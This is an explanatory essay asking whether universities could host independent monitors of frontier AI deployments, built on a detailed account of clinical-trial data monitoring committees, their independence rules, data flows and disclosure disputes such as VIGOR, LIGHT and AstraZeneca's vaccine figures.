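# Could universities host independent monitors of frontier AI deployments?

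## What would a university-based monitor do, and what is the medical model for it?

A few companies build the most capable AI models, monitor how they behave in use, and decide when to restrict or withdraw them. A university-based monitor would be a standing group of outsiders that sees evidence from models in use and can recommend limits or a halt.

Medicine has worked on the question of independent monitoring since the 1960s. When a company tests a new drug on patients, a small committee of outside experts, called a data monitoring committee (DMC) or, in some trials, a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB), often reviews the results as they accumulate and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. Universities also take part through academic research organisations (AROs), which are university-affiliated and usually non-profit bodies that design, run or analyse trials,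 often under contract to the company whose product is being tested. An AI monitor based on this model would be affiliated with a university, like an ARO, and would review evidence about an AI deployment and advise the company, like a DMC. It would also share the DMC's lack of power to make the company follow its advice.

### Who does what in a drug trial

Suppose a company has developed a pill to prevent second heart attacks. It plans to enrol 6,000 patients at 80 hospitals and follow them for four years. Half will take the pill and half an identical-looking placebo. The company is the trial's sponsor, meaning it starts the trial and is legally responsible for it. The doctors who enrol and treat the patients are the investigators. An ARO collects and checks the hospitals' data for a fee. This makes it a contract research organisation under US law, which defines the term to include anyone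 who takes on part of a sponsor's duties as an independent contractor.

A computer assigns each patient to the pill or the placebo at random. With thousands of patients, differences in age, smoking and severity of illness roughly even out between the groups, so a large and lasting difference in deaths is probably due to the pill. The trial is also blinded, meaning neither patients nor doctors know who is getting which. A doctor who knew might look harder for side effects in one group, and a patient who knew he was on the placebo might drop out.

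The roles in the table follow *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide for trial sponsors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

| Party | What it sees while the trial runs | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Results pooled across both groups | Whether to start, change or stop the trial |
| Investigators | Their own patients, without knowing who takes the pill | Whom to enrol, and each patient's care |
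| ARO | The hospitals' data, normally without group labels | Whatever the sponsor has delegated |
| Ethics board (in the US, an institutional review board) | The trial plan, then new safety information, normally pooled | Whether the trial may begin and go on at the hospitals it oversees |
| Independent statistician | All results, split by group | Nothing; prepares the DMC's reports |
| DMC | All results, split by group | What to recommend to the sponsor |
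| Regulator | Reports of serious and unexpected reactions | Whether the drug may go on sale |

Two years into the trial, 99 patients have died. The company sees only this total, and it had expected about 100 deaths by now, so nothing looks wrong to it. The independent statistician, who works outside the company and has the list of who takes what, counts 61 deaths on the pill and 38 on the placebo. If the pill had no effect on survival, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance in just under 3% of such trials.

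That is worrying but not conclusive. The statistician's comparison is an interim analysis, one made before the trial has finished, and the more of these a committee makes, the more likely it is to see a frightening split by chance. DMCs therefore use a stopping boundary, a threshold fixed in advance that the evidence must cross before they advise stopping early. Somebody still has to know about the 61 and the 38, because 3,000 people have been assigned to take the pill.

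Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, gives the extreme example of a trial that ends with 200 deaths in one group and five in the other. It would draw severe criticism, because the difference would have been clear far earlier and many of the 200 need not have died. She also describes the opposite mistake of stopping too early. In the early days, investigators routinely read their own interim results and often stopped as soon as a difference reached nominal statistical significance, which made false findings more likely.

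Doctors' reports of individual cases are enough to identify some drug reactions. FDA gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, where a single case can be enough to judge whether the drug was the cause. Heart attacks among older patients are different because they also occur without the drug. An individual case file can't show whether the drug caused the heart attack. Researchers can only determine that by comparing the rate among patients taking the drug with the rate in a comparison group.

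The company cannot do the comparison itself, because people who know which way the results are leaning may run the rest of the trial differently, or leave others suspecting that they did. The FDA treats results as unblinded even when the groups are labeled only A and B. Not seeing the interim results also helps the company. If another firm publishes news about a similar drug, the company can change its own trial in response without anyone suspecting that it is rescuing a failing product.

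The DMC looks at benefits as well as harms, since a pill that prevents many heart attacks might be worth some extra bleeding. It usually recommends continuing the trial as designed, but it can also suggest a lower dose, a pause in enrolment, a new warning to patients, or an end to the trial. The sponsor decides whether to accept the recommendation.

### How the committees spread

Before DMCs, the people responsible for a trial generally monitored it themselves. Ellenberg describes early randomised trials in which the investigators, the funder or a steering committee chosen by the funder monitored the data. Often, the results of these trials were widely known and there was no accepted numerical rule for acting on them.

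The change came with the Coronary Drug Project, a publicly funded American trial of the mid-1960s in people who had survived a heart attack. It was very large for its day, with 8,341 participants and 53 clinical sites (DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, 2006, *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*). The trial's record at Washington University in St. Louis lists six treatment groups: two doses of oestrogen, three other drugs and a placebo. A Policy Board of respected scientists with no part in the trial advised its funder, the National Heart Institute. The institute was unsure how best to govern a trial of this size, and in 1967 it commissioned a report from a committee under Bernard Greenberg.

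The Greenberg Report called an outside board of senior scientists "almost essential". It also asked for a way to end a trial early, on grounds that DeMets and colleagues reproduce: the data might answer the question sooner than expected, the trial might prove unable to reach its aims, or advances elsewhere might make it superfluous. Under its proposal, the institute itself could end a trial only if consultants recommended it. According to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, the report's call for periodic review of the data stimulated research into statistical methods for looking at results more than once.

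The Coronary Drug Project's investigators received the accumulating results until 1968. That April the Policy Board recommended withholding the results from them and forming a Safety Monitoring Committee to review the data regularly. By present standards the committee was hardly independent. Its first members were institute staff, data centre staff, the chairman of the trial's steering committee, the director of the laboratory that read the electrocardiograms, and one outside statistician. Other outsiders joined later, and the committee referred safety problems to the Policy Board. The first DMC-like body therefore had close access to the data but little independence from the trial, which the separate Policy Board provided. Anyone designing a monitor for AI might bear in mind that medicine did not begin with fully independent committees.

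The heart institute built such committees into its later trials, and other parts of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, developed their own systems. According to *The Role of SDAC in Health Model* (2019), funding for large American trials gradually shifted from the NIH to the pharmaceutical industry, which meant adapting the NIH model to companies' needs. DMCs became more common in industry trials from the 1990s, especially where patients faced death or serious illness. The Society for Clinical Trials' *SCT DMC Training Initiative* estimates that hundreds of DMCs, perhaps thousands, now operate, and says that few of their members have had any formal training for the role.

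FDA set out its expectations in guidance issued in March 2006 and published a draft replacement in February 2024. FDA describes the draft on its website as neither final nor in effect, and it is not among the year's final documents in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, a list that runs to 20 October 2026. The 2006 guidance therefore still stands, and it is advisory, as its replacement would be.

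US drug and device rules require a sponsor to set up a DMC only when an ethics board lets an emergency trial enrol patients who cannot give consent. A patient in shock after a car crash, for example, cannot weigh the risks of an experimental treatment, so the rules require an independent committee as one of the protections. DeMets and colleagues include a trial of this kind, of a haemoglobin product for shock after injury, among their case studies of treatments that turned out to be harmful. In other trials, DMCs are a matter of custom and policy. The NIH calls for monitoring committees in all phase III trials, the large late-stage comparisons, and the FDA "strongly recommends" a DMC wherever participants risk death or serious illness.

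Companies probably accept committees that they could legally do without partly because they need the regulator to believe their results. FDA warns that a trial's credibility can suffer severely if people think that interim results influenced changes to it, and without a credible trial, a company may have no drug to sell. The developer of a general-purpose AI model in the United States faces no comparable approval before release, so it would need some other reason to accept a voluntary monitor.

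### What monitoring an AI deployment means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label passes to new models as they appear. Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment is use by the public or by business customers, and internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems. Internal deployment can begin before any customer has used the model, so a monitor that followed only the public product would miss that period.

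Monitoring here means repeatedly examining what a model does in actual use, with the examiners able to recommend action on what they find. Before release, by contrast, testers set a model tasks, record how it performs and help the developer decide whether to release it, much as laboratory work helps a drug company decide whether to begin a trial. Even good tests can't show what will happen when millions of people bring the model problems that no tester thought of.

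Auditing paperwork is a separate task, which involves checking whether a company followed its own procedures and kept accurate records. In drug trials, this is done by clinical site monitors, whose title is confusing because they are auditors in this sense. They check that hospitals follow the trial plan, and they go through the individual case forms. They do not know which patients received which treatment, and FDA says they should never review the accumulating effectiveness results to guide decisions about the trial. In the invented heart trial, every form could be correct while the pill was killing people. In September 2026, six AI companies promised outside assessment in a voluntary agreement known as the White House accord. That assessment could in principle involve testing, auditing or monitoring, and a company that promises one of these has not promised the others.

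The drug trial is an imperfect model for monitoring AI. A trial usually gives a drug to a limited number of volunteers, with a comparison group and a planned end. A deployed AI model may be available to anyone who signs up, and nobody assigns a comparison group to go without it. Yet many of the harms people worry about, such as fraud or self-harm, resemble the heart attacks in the older patients because they also happen without AI, and a single case may be little evidence of whether the model made a difference.

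Speed is another difficulty. DeMets and colleagues report that the data monitoring committees of long trials typically meet every six to twelve months, though they can review safety data between meetings. An AI developer may have replaced a model before the next meeting. Short clinical trials pose a milder form of this problem. The FDA doubts that a committee is practical when a trial enrols patients quickly and follows them only briefly. If oversight is still critical, the agency suggests planned pauses, for instance before each dose increase, or faster review by an independent monitor. The obvious counterpart for AI would be a staged release, with a review before each expansion.

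The main points of comparison between medical and AI monitoring are independence, access to data and stopping. The sponsor of a medical trial usually helps choose the members of the data monitoring committee (DMC) and pays them, so medicine relies on conflict-of-interest rules to protect their independence. The DMC's advantage in access to data may be harder to reproduce in AI. A DMC is useful because it can see the separate counts for each trial group, such as 61 and 38, while the company sees only the total of 99. An AI developer already holds the detailed records, and an outside monitor starts with none. A trial sponsor that accepts a DMC's advice to stop can close enrolment and take patients off a pill, but halting a deployed AI model could cut off businesses that use it in their daily work. A university that recommended a halt would have no more power than a DMC to make the company comply.

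## How does a trial's monitoring committee stay independent of the company that pays for it?

A DMC's members depend on the company whose trial they check. They are chosen either by the company or by the trial's steering committee, which usually includes the company's own people. The company also pays their fees and often agrees to indemnify them, meaning it will cover their costs if somebody sues them over the trial.

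The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk describes how it manages these committees in *A Sponsor's Best Practice and Operating Principles to Manage Data Monitoring Committees* (Birck, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025). A member of its drug-safety staff works out what expertise a committee needs, leads the choice of the outside statistical firm and plans the meetings. If the committee recommends a major change, the company's internal safety committee decides how to respond.

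FDA's 2024 draft guidance allows the sponsor to pay committee members for serving, but says they should have no other significant tie to the sponsor and no part in designing or running the trial. The other safeguards are meant to stop that pay from affecting their judgement.

*Data monitoring committees* (Fleming, DeMets and colleagues, 2017) sets out best practice for these safeguards, following a two-day meeting of academics, officials and company scientists. Registration fees from eight companies paid for the meeting, and several of the authors sit on companies' committees. Their complaints about company contracts are more persuasive because they were criticising their own clients.

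### Choosing the members

Conflict rules are meant to keep people who stand to gain or lose from the result off the committee. FDA says members should have no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their committee pay. It also advises against appointing people with strong known views about the treatment, because they may find it hard to read the data objectively.

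Novo Nordisk goes further and excludes investigators in any of its trials, members of its advisory boards, and anyone on the monitoring committee for a rival drug that works in the same way against the same disease. While someone serves on a committee, the company blocks their name in its directories of experts so that no other department offers them work.

These rules also exclude people who know the subject. A cardiologist able to judge what 61 deaths against 38 might mean has probably done research for a company that makes heart drugs. In NPR's *Q&A* (2006), a US public radio interview, the statistician David DeMets said that absolute separation might lower a committee's expertise, which would be bad for patients as well as the sponsor. He admitted that it was not always clear where to draw the line.

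In practice the company decides what counts as a conflict of interest. Birck and colleagues say that regulators' guidelines don't define the term clearly, so the sponsor has to make a subjective judgement. Novo Nordisk has asked members whose outside work changed to choose between that work and the committee, and in rare cases it has ended their contracts. The company may be acting in good faith, but a less scrupulous sponsor could use the same power to remove a member it found inconvenient. Under the FDA's draft guidance, every committee should have a procedure for telling the agency when a member leaves and why, which offers some protection. But sponsors would still vet the candidates, whereas Klein, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Data and Safety Monitoring Board Best Practices in Clinical Trials*, call for annual disclosures and independent vetting.

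### The charter and the closed session

A charter prevents people from changing the committee's rules once they know the results. It sets out the committee's purpose, when it meets, who may attend, what data it receives and what it can recommend. The FDA wants all members to agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Either the company or the committee may write the first draft. Novo Nordisk starts from its own template and discusses it with the committee before the chair and the company sign.

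A charter can also restrict the committee. Fleming and colleagues complain that charters have become longer and more legalistic. Some limit the number of meetings, and others confine the committee to safety data, so it cannot weigh harms against benefits. A committee that had just seen 61 deaths against 38 might want to meet again within weeks, and a cap on meetings could prevent that. Fleming and colleagues want the committee to share the lead in drafting the charter. They prefer a charter that sets out principles and has members talk until they reach a consensus.

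Klein and colleagues worry more about vagueness. They want explicit voting procedures and stopping criteria, and at least three physicians on the committee to make a tied vote less likely. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one considers whom each rule restrains. A precise rule can protect the committee by setting a deadline for the sponsor to hand over data, or protect the sponsor by limiting what the committee may ask for.

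Most committees divide their meetings into open and closed sessions. Company staff and investigators can attend the open session to discuss topics such as enrolment, dropouts and data quality, but they don't see results by treatment group. Only the members and the independent statistician attend the closed session, where they examine those results. This lets the company explain its trial without learning which treatment is doing better, and it lets members speak freely because the people who hired them aren't in the room.

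The order of the sessions can affect the committee's independence. Fleming and colleagues prefer to begin with a closed session because the committee is then more likely to control the agenda. Novo Nordisk begins with an open session, after its own staff meet to agree the agenda. Fleming and colleagues accept that opening this way can work if the chair is strong and experienced.

### A conflicted chair in the Vioxx trial

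In 1999 the drug company Merck was running a trial called VIGOR, which compared its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, with an older one, naproxen. The trial's five-member monitoring committee saw a growing excess of harmful events among patients taking Vioxx. At its last meeting, that December, the committee decided that the heart problems seen in the trial were not serious enough to stop it. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 as evidence mounted that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

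NPR later investigated the committee, and the blog post *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006) quotes NPR's findings at length. The chair and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he took the role. A Merck employee attended all the meetings, including the private deliberations, and wrote the minutes.

The committee had asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible, but Merck wanted to wait. When the chair insisted, the company proposed to count only the problems reported to it by a date one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. As a result, Merck's article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* left out three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients. Soon after agreeing, the chair signed a contract to sit on a Merck advisory board for $5,000 a day, for 12 days over two years. By then the committee had held its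 last formal meeting, but some patients were still taking the trial drugs.

The chair told NPR that he had always used his independent medical judgement, and that the committee had finished its task before he joined the advisory board. A lawyer for Merck said that the employee's presence had not stifled discussion. The committee also had a scientific reason to hesitate. It said it could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them, and without a placebo group the trial could not easily show which. Curt Furberg, who co-wrote *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, replied that there was no good evidence that naproxen had a protective effect. He and other experts thought in retrospect that the trial should have ended early.

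Ellenberg points out that nobody can prove whether a financial tie influenced a committee member. A committee without such ties might have made the same decision. That is a good reason to forbid them in advance, particularly since committees often face evidence that reasonable people could read either way.

The current rules would cover the stock and the employee's presence in the closed session. The advisory contract is harder to address, because neither FDA's draft nor Novo Nordisk's account includes a waiting period before a former member can take other work from the sponsor. A member who hopes for such work has a reason to please the sponsor while still serving. Rules for an AI monitor would have to address the same incentive, since AI companies hire many of the people qualified to monitor them.

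### A public funder that would not leave the room

The Women's Health Initiative included two trials of hormone therapy, which together enrolled more than 27,000 postmenopausal women. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, which had run the Coronary Drug Project under an earlier name, funded the Initiative. The institute had no product to sell, which might have made its monitoring board's work easier.

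The institute's director appointed the board, according to *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007), which institute staff co-wrote. Those staff had access to the unblinded results, which a company sponsor would not normally see. Ellenberg, drawing on the board's own account in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* (Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues, 2007), writes that institute representatives took a full part in the meetings. The institute was unwilling to let the board discuss its recommendations without them, and at times it pressed the board about what to recommend.

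Wittes and colleagues say that the board spent several years deliberating after an early sign that the hormones were unexpectedly harming the heart and blood vessels. The board recommended warning the participants in 2000 and again in 2001. In 2002 it unanimously recommended stopping the trial of oestrogen plus progestin, and the institute agreed. So the pressure had not stopped the board from giving unwelcome advice. But without private sessions, outsiders can't easily tell how far any particular recommendation was the board's own.

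A public agency can want a trial to succeed even when it has no financial stake. Fleming and colleagues note that agency staff may have helped to design a trial and obtain money for it, which gives them an intellectual stake. Ellenberg observes that the outside experts on a committee often depend on the National Institutes of Health for research grants, and may not want to persist with advice that its staff dislike. She also cites a 2009 paper on the heart institute's procedures, according to which, when the institute is unhappy with a recommendation, it works with the committee on a revised version that the institute will accept.

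The heart institute has since changed its policy to allow private sessions. The infectious diseases institute bars staff with any scientific involvement in a study from its interim monitoring. Practice still varies, and *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that boards for government-funded trials often include a non-voting representative of the sponsor. A government-funded AI monitor at a university would need the right to meet without its funder as well as without the companies. Many academics depend on government grants, so public money could influence them too.

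### How independent should the statistician be?

In the traditional arrangement, the trial's main statistician also prepared the interim reports for the committee. This can undo the benefit of keeping the sponsor blinded. Ellenberg gives the example of a heart-failure study whose sponsor considers making survival the trial's main measure after another trial finds that a similar drug helps patients live longer. If the statistician advising on the change already knows the interim survival results, nobody can be sure that the advice is neutral.

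Most industry trials now use two statisticians. One works with the trial team on design and management, while the other analyses the interim data and reports to the monitoring committee. FDA's draft says this arrangement protects the trial best when the second statistician is independent of the sponsor and takes no part in discussions about changing the design.

Critics object that an independent statistician may not know the trial well enough. A statistician who helped design it is more likely to notice that an odd number comes from how a hospital fills in its forms, and can explain this to the committee. Ellenberg describes a compromise in which the original statistician keeps reporting to the committee, and a colleague who has not seen the interim data takes over only if the sponsor wants to change the design. Such changes are uncommon, so most trials would never need the second person.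 The weakness is that the original statistician still works closely with the trial's leaders while knowing which treatment is ahead.

Ellenberg thought in 2012 that opinion was moving towards having separate statisticians for the sponsor and the committee, provided that both knew the trial well, and Klein and colleagues now treat this as standard. Separation works only if the committee's statistician has enough time and money. Fleming and colleagues want that statistician to have all the trial's data and a budget for unplanned analyses. If the statistician has to ask the sponsor for an extra table of strokes, the sponsor can infer from the request that something may be wrong.

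The statistician's own organisation can also have a conflict of interest. It is sometimes an ARO, and it may manage the trial's hospitals and data as well as prepare the DMC's reports. It could then lose work if a report leads the committee to stop the trial.

### Pay and contracts

Committee members can accept a fee, but it must not depend on what they find. FDA considers a financial interest a potential conflict if the trial's outcome could substantially affect it, which would include a bonus for a successful drug. An ordinary fee for each meeting passes this test, although the fees end when the trial does.

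Fleming and colleagues accept that a sponsor may recruit and pay the monitoring committee's members directly, but they suggest that the academic leaders of the steering committee could recruit them and the centre that handles the trial's data could pay them. The money would still come from the sponsor, but members would not have to negotiate their contracts with it.

Many companies give DMC members an unsuitable contract, the same one they use for consultants who help develop products. Fleming's group wants a contract that treats members as independent scientists whose first duty is to the patients and the integrity of the trial. Members also usually promise confidentiality for a substantial period after the trial ends, and it is unclear what they can do if they believe the sponsor has misled patients or the public about its results. Such cases are rare, but they have led people to consider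 whether committees need some form of mediation.

### Who pays if somebody sues?

An injured patient might sue a trial's monitoring committee for not stopping the trial sooner, or an investor might sue it for stopping a good drug too soon. Few committees have faced lawsuits, but Fleming and colleagues report that several members had been defendants or had to testify in the decade before their paper. Such members could lose a lot of money and working time. Indemnity is meant to keep fear of such losses from affecting the committee's discussions.

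Some companies offer committee members very poor legal protection. Fleming's group objects to contracts that require members to indemnify the company, or that cover them only if they use the company's lawyers, whose first duty, Ellenberg notes, is to the company. The group also rejects exceptions for negligence that don't say who decides whether a member was negligent. It proposes that members lose cover only if a court finds gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. Some people at the 2015 meeting feared that such broad protection would encourage risky decisions. Others replied that car insurance usually covers negligent drivers too, and most of the panel favoured strong cover.

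Publicly funded trials have a different problem because the federal Antideficiency Act prohibits the National Institutes of Health from indemnifying people who are not government employees. Several of its institutes have therefore arranged cover through contractors. Ellenberg would prefer committee members to buy their own insurance and include the cost in their fees. Insurers would first need to estimate the risk, which is difficult because the cases her colleagues know of all ended in confidential settlements.

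### Taking the choice away from companies

Some critics want an independent public body, rather than the sponsor, to choose the members of a trial's monitoring committee. Ellenberg replies that a single organisation could hardly find the right experts for every trial the drug industry runs. In 2006, DeMets told NPR that there were already too few experienced people to give every trial a committee.

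Ellenberg suggests letting companies propose committee members and giving someone else the power to reject them. A central ethics board could do this if it covered the whole trial, since dozens of hospital boards could not each investigate the same people. FDA could also do it, since it already screens members of its own advisory committees for conflicts, but it would need more staff to do this for trials. A veto could have kept the Merck shareholder from becoming chair, but it would have helped less in the Women's Health Initiative, where the pressure came after the appointments.

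Her objection to a central appointing body depends on there being many trials. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so a single body could more plausibly choose all their monitors, if it could find enough experts who neither work for those companies nor hope to.

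## How do trial monitors get their data, and who else may see it?

A DMC gets all its data from the hospitals, the company or firms that the company pays. Even a committee with no conflicts of interest will miss a problem if the hospitals enter their data late or the company is slow to sort doubtful cases.

### One heart attack, from the hospital to the committee

Suppose a man in the invented heart trial has a heart attack in early July. Research staff at his hospital enter it in the trial database, and the ARO checks the entry and asks them about anything missing. A panel of specialists then reads his records, without knowing whether he was taking the pill, and decides whether the event meets the trial's definition of a heart attack. This step is called adjudication. FDA's draft guidance says the DMC should not adjudicate cases, because it has access to the results by group. A member who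 knew the pill was doing badly might judge a doubtful case differently.

Because the database changes daily, each report has a cutoff date. After the cutoff, data staff send a copy to the independent statistician, who matches patients to treatments. Until then, the man's heart attack doesn't count for or against the pill. Klein and colleagues give an example deadline of seven days after the cutoff for this transfer. They want members to receive the reports five to ten days before a meeting, and they say committees typically meet every three to six months. If the man fell ill just after one cutoff and the next came six months later, the DMC would probably not see his heart attack in its tables until late January.

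Some trials report urgent events sooner. In *A patient-centered deprescribing intervention for hospitalized older patients with polypharmacy*, a US trial of reducing older patients' medicines, investigators must report a death to the funder within 48 hours, although the monitoring board meets only twice a year. In *Influenza vaccination in patients with acute heart failure (PANDA II)*, a Chinese trial of flu vaccination, the independent statistician writes a safety report after every five suspected unexpected serious reactions or every ten serious events. By contrast, *Mobile.net*, a trial of text-message reminders for people with psychosis, relied on a national register whose data reached the researchers a year late, so they could not do an interim analysis.

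The COVID-19 vaccine trials put this system under unusual strain. A single 11-member DMC oversaw all the vaccine trials funded by the US government, most of which had 30,000 to 40,000 participants. In *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, who were members and staff of that committee, say it received at least several reports of serious events a week, discussed them by email, and sometimes met at weekends. The statisticians who prepared its closed reports had a contract with the company but were otherwise independent of it. The committee also asked companies to pause enrolment at hospitals that had fallen behind with data entry. An AI monitor might similarly ask a company not to expand a deployment while its reports were overdue.

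One trial participant who had received Janssen's vaccine developed a blood clot in the brain with a low platelet count. The trial paused, the data monitoring committee endorsed restarting it, and no further cases appeared among the participants. After the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use, similar cases appeared among the public, and US agencies recommended pausing its use. Vaccination resumed ten days later, after further review. Even a trial of that size could not show how often such a rare harm would occur.

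### What the open and closed reports contain

The DMC's report usually has two parts, matching the open and closed sessions of its meetings. The open part covers how the trial is being run, with all figures pooled across the groups. The company also receives this part and passes on what the hospitals and ethics boards need. The closed part gives deaths, side effects and other outcomes for each group separately.

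Outcomes pooled across both groups in a trial can lead people to guess whether the treatment works. In the heart trial the company learned little from them, because it expected about 100 deaths and saw 99. But a 2018 article by Fleming and colleagues describes a cancer trial in which doctors expect about 15% of patients on the standard treatment to survive two years. If survival across both groups is 25%, people will conclude that the new drug works, and if it is 10%, that it doesn't. They may act on that conclusion even if it is wrong. Fleming and colleagues would therefore show pooled outcomes only to the few people who need them to run the trial.

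Under FDA's draft, the closed report should cover benefit as well as harm. A committee needs both kinds of evidence before it advises stopping a trial. In an example from Fleming and colleagues, a committee that saw only the extra bleeding caused by a clot-preventing drug might advise stopping a useful drug. FDA accepts that a separate safety team may work without the effectiveness results, but that team generally decides only whether to recommend a safety report to the agency.

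Some trials have also labelled the groups A and B without telling the DMC which is which, to keep members objective. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the committee did not learn which group was taking the drugs until 33 people in that group had died suddenly, against nine on placebo. It then promptly recommended stopping, but the labels may have delayed that decision. Full access also helps a committee catch mistakes. In two other trials, the pattern of results made no sense for the drug, and members noticed that somebody had swapped the treatment codes in their report.

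Data monitoring committees differ in what they are allowed to see. *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials* (Eckstein, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 charters. All 13 let the committee review effectiveness, and ten gave it results with the treatments identified. Under one company's charter, the committee was not given results in that form and had no way to ask for them. The sample is small because charters are hard to get. The researchers requested them for 18 published COVID-19 trials and obtained four.

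### Why almost nobody else may see the results

Early results are unstable, but people act on them. If patients hear that the pill is outperforming the placebo, they may refuse to risk getting the placebo, and those already taking the placebo may drop out. If doctors hear that the pill is doing worse, they may stop enrolling people. Either way, the trial may never produce a reliable answer. Investors also react to early results, which gives a company a reason to publish good ones and withhold bad ones.

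There are exceptions. A regulator sometimes approves a drug on interim results while the trial continues, so a small team at the company has to see those results to prepare the application. Fleming and colleagues want a written plan that names the team and binds it to secrecy. DMCs of related trials could also warn each other, but only one of Eckstein's 13 charters expressly allowed this. The COVID-19 committee needed such permission less because it oversaw several trials itself. When doctors in Europe reported clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, the committee looked for similar events in all its trials. One monitor covering several AI companies could make similar comparisons if the companies' contracts allowed it.

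### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested whether naltrexone-bupropion, an obesity drug sold as Contrave, was safe for the heart. It enrolled about 8,900 overweight and obese people at risk of heart disease and was to continue until 378 of them had suffered a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The aim was to rule out an increase in risk of more than 40%. The FDA agreed to consider approval earlier, after about a quarter of those events, if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk.

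They did, and FDA approved the drug in 2014. But the sponsor, Orexigen, had shown the confidential results to more than 100 people. When FDA found out, it said the company would have to run a second heart trial, according to NEJM (2015). The figures below come from Fleming and colleagues. The hazard ratio compares the rate of events on the drug with the rate on placebo, so a figure below 1 means a lower rate on the drug.

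| Period | Events on the drug | Events on placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2013 | 35 | 59 | 0.59 |
| November 2013 to March 2015 | 55 | 43 | 1.29 |
| Whole trial | 119 | 124 | 0.95 |

On 3 March 2015 the DMC reviewed the second batch of events, which pointed the opposite way from the first. It recommended continuing the trial and keeping the results confidential. The same day, Orexigen published the first batch in a US Securities and Exchange Commission filing about a patent that claimed a positive effect on the heart. Fleming and colleagues say the commission's rules did not formally require this. Investors therefore had results from 94 events, while the committee had just seen 192. BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015) reported that Orexigen's shares rose 32% to $7.64 as investors bought.

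The trial's steering committee, led by the cardiologist Steven Nissen, decided that the release had made it impossible to finish the trial as planned. It published the combined results, 90 events against 102, on 12 May, partly because patients were already taking the drug. Orexigen's shares fell 14% to $5.93, according to BioCentury's *Orexigen falls after LIGHT update and trial termination* (2015), and the companies accepted the recommendation to end the trial. The Hospitalist's *Research improprieties, misleading claims* reported that Nissen and his colleagues later traced the early benefit almost entirely to a 12-to-1 difference in deaths among people who had stopped taking the drug. That difference looks much more like chance than an effect of the drug.

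The trial ended with 243 events, too few and too compromised to establish whether the drug raised the risk by less than 40%. The data monitoring committee (DMC) kept the results secret throughout, but the company still published the favourable part. The public had only the old figures for ten weeks, until the steering committee issued a correction. If a monitor must stay silent while the company speaks, someone else needs to be able to publish the newer figures alongside the old ones.

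### AstraZeneca's outdated figures

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective against symptomatic disease in a trial of 32,449 people in the United States, Chile and Peru. Griffin's *Covid-19* reports that this figure was based on 141 cases. The data went up to 17 February.

The trial's DMC already had more information. *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), a Washington Post story reprinted in The Nation Thailand, describes the committee's letter to the company. The committee wrote that its members had earlier called the 79% figure "unstable" because many possible cases still awaited adjudication. With data up to 16 March, the figure was 75%. The committee advised releasing those results to the company, but strongly recommended that the company adjudicate 33 remaining cases, which could lower the figure to 69%.

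Late on Monday, the committee wrote to AstraZeneca and to government officials, complaining that the company had chosen the figure "most favorable for the study" over the most recent and complete one. Early on Tuesday, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the government institute that had set up the committee, said publicly that the company might have used outdated information. AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February cutoff in advance and that newer results were consistent with its announcement. On Thursday it published the fuller analysis. The University of Oxford (2021), whose scientists had developed the vaccine with AstraZeneca, reported that the vaccine was 76% effective in this analysis, based on 190 cases.

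The corrected figure was three points below the announced one and slightly above the committee's range. According to BloombergQuint, company executives were stunned that nobody had raised the concerns with them first. Stephen Evans, a drug-safety specialist in London, said that committees and investigators usually have such disagreements in private. Other scientists feared that the row would make people distrust vaccines. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, criticised how the data had been released but said the vaccine was very likely a good one.

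The committee had the stronger argument about the announcement. Fixing a cutoff in advance is good practice, but it does not oblige a company to publish a month-old number without mentioning a lower one. It is less clear that the institute needed to go public within hours, since the number changed little and vaccination depended heavily on trust. Waiting a day might have allowed a joint correction, but it would also have left the 79% figure unchallenged for longer.

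The committee saw the results before the company did, which is more than an AI monitor could expect. Even so, it needed the company to settle the doubtful cases before it could produce a firm figure. Its views also became public because of the way the trial was funded. The institute sat with the company on the group that received the committee's advice, and it was free to issue a statement. A DMC in a purely commercial trial has no such partner. A university monitor would need a similar partner, or a right to publish corrections that the company could not veto.

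### A mediator for disputes over disclosure

Three years before the AstraZeneca dispute, Fleming and colleagues suggested using a mediator when a DMC believes a sponsor is misleading patients or the public. Members who break their promise of confidentiality to speak out risk a lawsuit. If they say nothing, readers who see their names in the published paper may assume they agree with it.

Under the proposal, both sides would explain their concerns to a mediator, an expert whom both consider impartial. The mediator would then give an opinion on what the public should learn, and how soon. Fleming and colleagues suggest that a drug-industry trade association, the National Academy of Medicine or a professional society could choose the mediators. They expect companies to agree to mediation because it would help the companies' reputation for good science and ethics. That motive is probably weakest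 in a company whose share price depends on the disputed figure. A trade association would be an awkward choice, since its members are the companies that mediators would have to criticise.

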